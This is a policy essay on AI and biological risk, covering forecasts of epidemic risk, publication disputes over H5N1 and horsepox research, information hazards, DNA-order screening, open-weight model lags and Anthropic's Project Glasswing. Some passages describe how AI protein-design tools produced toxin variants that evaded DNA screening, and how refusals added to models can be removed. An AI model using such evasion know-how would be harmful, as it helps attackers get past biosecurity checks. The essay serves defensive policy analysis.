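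The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, that increase would raise the risk from 3 per cent to 14 per cent. With both stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the median annual estimate fell to about 0.4 per cent.

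Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have matched them in spring 2025, a few months after the experts answered and before the study came out.

The 1.5 per cent figure can't be taken as the current risk, because someone who imagines the capability arriving in the 2030s probably also imagines AI's other abilities by then and many more people who know how to use it. The capability arrived early, without those things. Novices in the Active Site trial who had models of the same generation were no more likely to finish the core tasks.

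The agreement between this study and Righetti's is weaker support than it looks, because he is an author of both and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey of his reviewers. The two studies also measure different things. The larger panel's question covers states, organised groups and laboratory accidents as well as lone attackers, but sets a death threshold ten times as high.

The Forecasting Research Institute went back to forecasters after the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 when they saw the results. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

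That increase is much smaller than simple multiplication would give, but it makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. If a quarter of the baseline risk came from people like the trial's participants, and their part grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same, the total would double. The total would grow less if states and accidents caused nearly all the baseline risk, and more if lone actors caused most of it. The forecasters' answers converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, but this agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

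### How far to trust such numbers

Righetti cites a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack over the next five years at 50 per cent.

Whether the experts were right depends on which attacks count. Bombers in Iraq tried to spread chlorine in 2006 and 2007, and on a strict reading of the survey question those were chemical attacks. If the experts meant an attack that killed large numbers of people, nobody carried one out with such a weapon in those years. Either way, a single outcome cannot show that a 50 per cent forecast was wrong. The survey is better evidence that experts took the danger seriously than that they could estimate its likelihood.

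In 2002 Martin Rees publicly predicted that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020, and in 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties, but the outcome of the bet depends on where the virus came from. Rees has a strong claim to have won if it escaped from a laboratory, while Pinker won if it passed from animals to people without any laboratory's involvement. Investigators have not settled the question, and both explanations still have informed supporters.

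The bet covered laboratory accidents as well as terrorism, so even a clear win for Rees would be little evidence about the effects of widespread access. A leak from a specialist institute would involve the few people who already had the knowledge and equipment, and the remedy would be better laboratory safety rules. The larger panel's question has a similar problem, because if an epidemic of unknown origin broke out in 2028, nobody could say whether the human-caused event had happened.

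Waiting won't help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the record to favour the first forecaster by ten to one, assuming the risk stayed constant, which it would not. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, wrote in a report cited by Righetti that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields very little information.

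Experts who write their assumptions down in a model can still disagree. Righetti cites two specialists, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions, as well as a comparable dispute about laboratory accidents. Such models can still help locate the disagreement. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred may find that they agree on five of the six quantities in a model, and can then focus on the sixth.

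Forecasts of intermediate events are easier to check, and their record is mixed. Experts underestimated how soon a model would know enough to do well on the troubleshooting test, expecting in the 2030s the result that o3 achieved in 2025. They and other forecasters also overestimated how many novices would finish the core tasks in the Active Site trial with AI's help. Superforecasters came closer to the trial's results than specialists in biosecurity and virology did, which suggests that knowing the subject and judging probabilities are separate skills. But one trial is limited evidence, and accurately predicting how students perform in a laboratory doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate how often someone will start an epidemic.

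### Doubts and warnings without numbers

Some researchers think these estimates are premature. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) argue that an estimate needs a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a reliable way to test that account. They reviewed research on two possibilities, that language models supply information and plans, and that AI-enabled biological tools help someone make new biological artefacts. They judged the existing studies to be preliminary, and often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency.

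That criticism was fair at the end of 2024, when most of the evidence was written plans. Righetti has since set out the first account step by step for one type of attacker, and the Active Site trial tested part of it with people doing physical work. Several of his inputs, especially R, remain little more than informed guesses. The criticism still largely applies to biological tools. Righetti's most alarming figure is his estimate for the discovery of new viruses, which no trial comparable to Active Site's supports.

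Peppin and colleagues' criticism does not show that the risk is low. A weak study should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk, whether it finds a large danger or none.

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could raise the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons. He gave no numerical estimate. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he called this potential "not yet realised", but said he would give it the greatest weight of all the ways people might misuse AI.

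Answering questions afterwards, he distinguished two dangers. "Comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain new abilities if the safeguards on AI failed, and AI might generate pathogens nobody had seen before. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, which will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

An intelligence chief sees evidence that academics don't, which is a reason to take him seriously. Perhaps his most informative remark was that for 25 years many terrorists would dearly have loved some kind of chemical, biological or radiological capability but had not found it easy to get. If he is right, a lack of interest doesn't fully explain why attacks have been rare, although terrorists who want "some kind of" capability don't necessarily want to cause a pandemic.

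His warning is hard to test because he gave no probability and no date. Security services do make dated forecasts about ordinary terrorism. Britain's threat level has been "severe" since April 2026, meaning an attack within six months is highly likely, according to NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*. Even a rough estimate like this for biological weapons would let people see in later years whether MI5 had become more or less worried.

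### Whether a five- to tenfold rise is a change in kind

The four tests from the first section give different answers when applied to these estimates.

Righetti's AI scenario doesn't pass the test for actors. He estimates that about 89,000 people not acting for a state could already engineer a virus, so AI has no state monopoly to break. AI would make this group 11 times as large and much less expert. If the estimate of 89,000 is far too high, and hardly anyone outside government programmes could engineer a virus, the same increase in ability would pass the test. The answer therefore depends on how many people can already do it, which nobody has measured directly.

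The scenario passes the ceiling test because a newcomer who could previously have killed perhaps dozens of people could now start an epidemic that kills 2.5 million, or 10 million at the top of Righetti's range. But he uses the same death toll in both columns, and people who are already capable could do just as much harm today. If his figures are right, private individuals could kill that many people before they had any help from AI, so the change in kind has already happened and AI would be speeding up what follows from it.

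If Righetti is right, the change in kind has already happened in biology, unnoticed, as published methods and mail-order DNA put the work within reach of tens of thousands of people. The lack of a catastrophe since then is some evidence that few of them want to use the ability, or that fewer people have it than Righetti thinks.

The discovery of new viruses is the part of his analysis that comes closest to raising the limit on what anyone, including experts, can do. It is also the second of McCallum's two dangers.

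None of the estimates shows a threshold. When the number of capable people rises elevenfold and the risk sevenfold, each doubling of the number multiplies the risk by about 1.75, which is less than proportional. In the survey that followed the Active Site trial, forecasters predicted that a fivefold benefit in a future trial would only double the risk, which is also less than proportional. These results give only limited reassurance, because Righetti's model could hardly have shown a threshold. It adds up the danger from separate attackers and leaves out anything that might make several attacks worse in combination, such as overwhelmed hospitals.

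*Control.* Righetti's scenario can't show a change here either, because he assumes that the authorities and other obstacles stop the same share of attackers in both columns. If, as the larger panel estimated, safeguards on models and the screening of DNA orders could bring the risk back from 1.5 per cent to 0.4, then familiar measures would still work, as the acceleration view predicts. But they would work only while someone can apply them. McCallum made his first warning conditional on the safeguards failing, and the developer of an open-weight model with the same capabilities would have no way to restore them.

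## What the question means for publishing dangerous knowledge

Nobody can take back a paper once people have read it, whereas a company can refuse a customer or switch off an account. Any control over a paper therefore has to come before publication. The people who decide are usually scientists, editors and firms, and they have no authority over anyone else who might publish the same thing.

### Kinds of information hazard

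In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt people but did not try to weigh them against its benefits.

Three of his types matter most here. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The Livermore physicists, for example, started with a large advantage because they knew somebody had already built a bomb. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has to find an effective method among countless ways to do harm, and defenders shorten that search if they publicly agree on what frightens them most.

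Deleting the details from a paper reduces the data hazard, but readers still learn that what it describes is possible. A new paper can also draw attention to old facts, so the common defence that "it's all on the internet already" addresses only the data hazard. Trying to suppress information can draw attention to it too. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

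### One optimist is enough

Suppose ten research groups have each made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group cares only about the public interest and judges independently, with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent.

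Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N people can each act alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking that the act is good, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. With 50 groups in the example, it is over 99 per cent. Ten groups would each have to be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time to bring their combined chance down to 10 per cent.

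The groups' judgements are unlikely to be fully independent, because scientists in a field read the same papers and share the same assumptions. If all ten groups always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would be 10 per cent. The true chance is between 10 and 65 per cent, and widespread access tends to move it towards the higher figure by making the groups more varied.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could talk to one another, or each could consider what they would believe if they learned that everyone else had decided against acting. They could also hold a vote, or imagine one and follow the likely result. If the ten groups published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from 65 per cent to about one in 7,000, again assuming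 independence. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They waited until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that some history counts against the principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes the same point its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that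 scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have corrected a worse bias towards deference.

The mavericks' record is good evidence about leaks and heresies that could embarrass a government or a church, but poor evidence about discoveries that could let one person start a pandemic, because hardly any of the cases people remember could have done that much harm.

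### Transmissible bird flu

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as stand-ins for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person.

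American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, whether the journals should publish the papers. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over either journal. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board advised unanimously in December 2011 that the papers should be published only if the details needed to repeat the work were removed. Its members wanted to tell the world that H5N1 might become a pandemic virus without helping anyone make one.

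Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the World Health Organization held a meeting in February 2012 and advised publishing both papers in full. The researchers presented further data there and revised their manuscripts. At the end of March the American board met again and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further revision.

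NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States seemed to be withholding useful results. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance was too weak to spot a newly transmissible virus before it spread.

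Both sides had read the same manuscripts and heard the same classified briefing. They also agreed that the country needed a way to share sensitive results only with people who had a legitimate use for them. No such system existed, so in practice the board had to choose between telling everyone and telling no one.

The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, as NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* notes. The Dutch government had looked into blocking Fouchier's paper with export controls, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Both H5N1 papers came out in 2012.

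The dispute had more effect on later research than on the two papers. Epstein writes that influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year. In 2013 the US health department began requiring special review before it funded such experiments. After accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House suspended funding for some work on influenza and two other viruses until it had a new policy. These rules moved the decision to an earlier stage, when fewer people know anything worth hiding, but they applied only to government-funded research.

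### Horsepox

That gap mattered in the next dispute, which was over work by David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta. They made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, with modest funding from an American drug company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Only two laboratories are officially allowed to keep the smallpox virus, and very few people now have any protection against it.

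According to NTI, American rules on dangerous research did not apply to the synthesis of horsepox virus because a private company had paid for the work and it took place abroad. The rules probably would not have covered it even in a federally funded American laboratory, since horsepox was not on their list of agents. Noyce and Evans (2018) say in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they obtained every approval their university required, took legal advice and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

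Several scientists and public health specialists wrote to the publisher of *PLOS ONE* to argue against publishing the paper. The publisher replied that an internal committee had reviewed the paper and that publication would go ahead. According to World News Group, the journal said the committee had agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. The publisher did not release the committee's deliberations. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, called the committee's assurance "woefully insufficient" in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research* (2018). The paper appeared in January 2018.

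Noyce and Evans argued that talented scientists did not need their paper and that other people could not use it, because the work takes advanced training, inside knowledge and good facilities. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) likewise suggests, in a corrected passage, that Noyce and Evans's paper might help only experienced actors. This limits the harm, but most of the specialists quoted earlier on the AI debate worry more about experienced actors than about novices.

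The benefits were also disputed. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, added that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared its own horsepox sample, making the synthesis unnecessary. He also rejected the argument that the experiment was useful because it proved synthesis was possible, since the same argument would justify creating almost any danger.

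*Science* had reported the result in July 2017, six months before the journal decided, so rejecting the paper would have prevented little of the idea hazard. It would have withheld the method but not the news that it had worked. Inglesby thinks journals are a poor last line of defence for another reason. Even if many reject a paper, it takes only one to publish it, which is the unilateralist's curse in practice. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) proposes that scientists in a few risky fields submit their plans to expert review before they begin.

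### A weakness in DNA screening

Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign known toxins on a computer in ways that DNA suppliers' screening software often failed to recognise. The project began in late 2023, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Like computer security specialists who find a new software flaw, the researchers told suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers in confidence, and helped to develop and distribute fixes before telling the public.

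*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in October 2025, left out the most sensitive data and code. Some of the officials and specialists Microsoft consulted had wanted full disclosure so that other researchers could check the work and build on it, while others had urged restraint. As a compromise, researchers can apply for access through a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, whose committee checks who they are and why they want the material. The material is divided into tiers, with tighter restrictions on more hazardous material. Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the system running and set rules for releasing material once the risk subsides.

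This was close to the mechanism that the American board had wanted in 2012, and Microsoft believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted one. It is too early to know whether the committee will turn away the right people or whether the files will stay restricted.

The updated software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, although the designs were computer predictions and might not have worked. The update also protects only the suppliers who use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) acknowledges that most screening of DNA orders was still voluntary and uneven in June 2026.

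### When disclosure helps defenders

Microsoft could borrow practices from computer security because its problem resembled a software flaw. A limited number of suppliers ran the screening software, and an update could correct most of the weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that many scientific discoveries expose weaknesses that are harder to fix.

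"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders depends on those two factors and also on whether a remedy exists, how many people will work on it and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

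The case for publishing software flaws is strong by this standard, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have been worse still, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a bomb. The case for publishing research on how to make a pathogen falls between these and depends heavily on whether a vaccine or treatment is feasible.

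Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication gives the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps capable people who would not quite have reached it themselves, working code helps the less skilled, and the parameters of a trained AI model help people who cannot afford to train one.

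They also reject the popular excuse that another group will soon publish anyway. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. They want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should adopt. That is sensible advice within a field whose members might follow it, but it offers little protection from a group that doesn't care about the field's norms.

For AI research, they tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant share of cases, because many of the weaknesses AI exploits are social and hard to patch. For example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise their colleagues.

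### When no single paper is the hazard

Editors and review boards judge one manuscript at a time, so they can approve a set of papers that together supply everything needed for a dangerous task, even though each decision looks reasonable. Suppose the task needs ten pieces of knowledge, each in a different paper. Reviewers of the first nine papers can truthfully say that each is harmless on its own, and reviewers of the tenth can say that it adds little to what is already public.

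Until recently the ten papers were still hard to find, understand and combine. An AI model can search a large literature, explain terms and connect results from separate fields. It can also suggest which of many possibilities deserve a closer look, and so shorten the search that Bostrom describes in his account of attention hazards.

A good AI assistant extends what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone to include less skilled people, because it helps them use the same publication. A paper that was safe to publish in 2018 because only experts could follow it may no longer be safe in 2028. Editors cannot predict what software will be able to do with a manuscript ten years after they judge it.

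The evidence so far is mixed, since AI helped novices much more clearly with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Noyce and Evans point out that the methods sections of scientific papers leave out details that experts already know, so even a model trained on every paper would lack some necessary details.

### Filtering data and withholding models

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents about it from the training data. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and the UK AI Security Institute reported testing this method on models small compared with the leading ones. Filtering out documents about dangerous biology left the models' unrelated abilities intact, and the models resisted a good deal of later training meant to put the knowledge back. But they could still use the missing information if it was supplied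 with the question, for example by a search tool.

Filtering training data therefore limits what a model remembers more than how well it can reason about what it reads. It is still useful for open-weight models, because every copy lacks the filtered knowledge, while a refusal that the developer added later is easier to remove. Filtering works best for knowledge that is rare and has few peaceful uses. Much of virology is useful for both vaccines and weapons, so a strict filter would also make the model less useful to vaccine developers.

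Biological design tools raise a similar problem, because specialists with suitable data can give a general model knowledge it lacks, as the Stanford team did before it designed its viruses. The availability of that data therefore matters as much as the original filter.

The other response is to keep the model's parameters, or weights, on the developer's own computers. OpenAI tried this for a time in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. A leading model now costs far too much for two students to copy, but a rival company or a government can still train and release a comparable one.

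Anthropic could ban accounts and restrict users in 2025 and 2026 only because it had kept its models' weights, but the misuse records from those years show that some of the people it refused turned to models with looser safeguards. Withholding weights is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because if ten companies have models of similar ability, the least cautious company decides whether the public can download one.

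### What secrecy costs

Bostrom's list of hazards has no matching list of benefits, and the benefits of openness are easy to undervalue because they are spread among many people. Other scientists find mistakes in published work and use it for purposes its authors never considered. Health officials in countries where bird flu circulates need research on the virus more than officials in Washington do. Any committee that decides who has a legitimate use for such research may favour famous universities over unknown ones.

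Openness also lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publication gives some transparency about research the public would otherwise not know about, and that people need this to hold laboratories to account. In the horsepox dispute, for example, critics could examine the paper but not the deliberations of the committee that approved it.

The US government has tried to avoid some of these problems by considering publication before it funds research. Epstein describes a condition in the 2013 rules that researchers must expect to share their results widely for the benefit of global health. On that principle, an experiment whose results would be too dangerous to share should not receive funding. This is simpler than arguing about publication after the work is done, but reviewers must predict results that may surprise the scientists themselves.

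### Buying time or keeping control for good

Withholding knowledge delays its spread only until someone else discovers or leaks it. If one other group could make the discovery and has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year, secrecy lasts ten years on average. If ten groups could, each with the same chance, it lasts about a year and a half. With a hundred groups, it will almost certainly end within a year. Widespread access to tools lets more groups make the discovery, and so shortens the delay.

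If wider access only accelerates known risks, even a short delay can be worthwhile. Suppose the spread of some knowledge creates a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until a defence arrives in 20 years. The total risk is about 18 per cent, and keeping the knowledge secret for the first five years reduces it to about 14 per cent. But if nobody starts work on the defence until the knowledge is public, secrecy postpones the 20-year dangerous period without shortening it, and the total risk is still about 18 per cent.

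If widespread access changes the risk in kind, and no defence is expected, delaying publication helps much less. A 1 per cent yearly risk that never ends adds up to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century, and a five-year delay lowers that only to 62 per cent, so such knowledge would need lasting control.

Attempts to keep scientific knowledge secret for good have a discouraging record. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell no one. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were finding the same thing, and Bostrom and colleagues note that he was right. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared a German bomb. The workings of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew, stayed secret until *The Progressive* published them in the late 1970s. That is a long time, but those governments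 had strong reasons to keep the secret and the means to do so. A discovery that thousands of private laboratories could make would not have that protection.

Controls on materials have lasted better than controls on information. Fissile material mostly did not spread, even though bomb designs did. Governments have kept smallpox out of circulation since its eradication by limiting who may hold the virus. Synthetic DNA weakens that control, so Noyce and Evans's proposal deserves attention despite the dispute over their paper. They think attempts to stop a technology always fail, and would instead regulate its products and the materials needed to make them. Checking DNA orders is one such measure, and it can work even after everyone has read the paper. If a danger needed no material or service that anyone could check, the remaining option would be close to Bostrom's preventive policing.

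A researcher who doesn't know which view is right can still consider how easily each mistake could be corrected. Publication can't be undone, but a researcher who withholds a paper can still publish it the next year, although anyone who would have used it sooner loses out. This is a reason to wait when the worst plausible harm is a pandemic and defenders would gain little from the details. It is not a reason to withhold the far larger body of research that could at worst help someone do as much harm as a stick of dynamite already can.

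## What the question means for which technologies to build first

Secrecy mostly delays the danger, and the delay does little good unless somebody uses it to build a defence. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed making it a central aim of policy to get protective technologies before dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development.

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and that a ban is hardest to enforce when the work needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but one breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines,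 antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, 2022) sorts technologies by how they affect one another's risks. A *risk-increasing* technology makes harm more likely, as cheap made-to-order DNA might. A *safety* technology makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, for example by checking DNA orders. A *defensive* technology limits the harm without changing the risky technology, as an air filter does. A *substitute* does the same useful job with less risk, such as a way to make a vaccine without growing a live virus. A government that cannot slow a risky technology can still pay for the other three kinds.

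In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, revised a similar proposal he made in 2023. He calls it "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". He adds the condition that a defence should not give more power to a central authority, because central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. For instance, he blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. So he favours defences that people can own and inspect, such as air filters, cheap virus detectors and vaccines with published recipes, over anything like the surveillance tags that Bostrom imagined.

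### The adaptation buffer

Differential development needs a deadline, because whether a defence arrives in time depends on when the danger spreads. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, offers one for AI. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is her response to a proposal by Hendrycks and two co-authors to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

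Toner objects that matching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, even though the best model costs more and more to train. A government that wants to keep one fixed capability scarce, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen, would therefore have to control smaller and smaller computers. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb also kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with a few large plants and end up watching everyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

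She proposes instead to use the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting a capability before it appears. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related case, treating adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

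The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly measures the buffer. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag in computer attacks at four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

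Suppose a defence takes D months to develop and install, the lag is L months, and defenders have W months of warning before the capability first appears. Society is then exposed for D − L − W months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The table assumes no advance warning.

| Lag before wide availability | Defence that takes 3 months | Defence that takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Ready 1 month early | 20 months exposed |
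| 7 months | Ready 4 months early | 17 months exposed |

A short delay in release can give a quick defence enough time to be ready. If the lag shrank to two months, the three-month defence would arrive a month late, and holding the model back for another month would close that gap. For the slow defence, the same extra month would reduce the exposure only from 22 months to 21. The practical way to have a slow defence ready in time is to start 17 to 20 months before the capability exists, based on a forecast that may be wrong. Toner thinks the forecast for AI help with known pathogens was already clear enough to start work when she wrote.

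A series of dangers is worse than a single one. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every year, spreads after four months and takes 24 months to counter. Every defence arrives eventually, but from the fourth month onwards at least one capability has always spread and has no defence yet, even though no single capability has changed in kind.

### What the calculation leaves out

The length of the lag is uncertain. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, one of the two Chinese models, was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. On the other hand, AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated the open models, and the newsletter Interconnects points out that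 standard tests run models in simpler software than they were trained to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Even with a lag of eight months, the slow defence would leave society exposed for 16 months.

An average may also be a poor guide to a sudden jump. According to AISI, two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability since its testing began. AISI does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule, or that its findings apply to other fields. In biology the buffer can be much shorter or much longer. Most biological design tools are open from the day they appear, so defenders have no buffer unless someone saw the tools coming. But a capable chatbot doesn't supply laboratory skills,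 and if an attacker still has to learn to grow cells, defenders gain extra months or years.

It is also unclear when the danger starts. Criminals have already done serious damage with closed models that anyone can rent, so it can start before a model is openly released. Skilled groups, with their larger budgets, can use a new model before most people can.

Finally, a real defence reaches some people long before others, but the calculation treats it as absent one day and complete the next. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. A country might have an excellent defence after three months and still have hospitals without it after three years.

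### Giving defenders the tool first

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to create a buffer through a programme called Project Glasswing. It kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could repair their own systems. It also committed 100 million dollars in free usage.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update says that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous release with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those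 and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious.

Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. They had fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, according to dashboard figures posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

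In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, called it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. AISI's tests independently support the claim that Mythos's cyber abilities were exceptional, though GPT-5.5 showed a comparable jump in the same month. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic follows the industry custom of keeping a flaw private for up to 90 days so that users can update first. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check how serious the flaws are in the meantime. As for the lack of patches, Anthropic says that it probably missed some repairs and that most of the 90 days had yet to run.

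Even on a generous view, maintainers have little time. If 62 per cent of the 6,202 flaws are serious, nearly 3,900 need repair in the open-source projects alone. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. To finish by then, maintainers would have to repair between 325 and 650 serious flaws a month, and they repaired 75 in the programme's early phase. Companies that own their code can move faster. Customers of a related Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model already on public sale.

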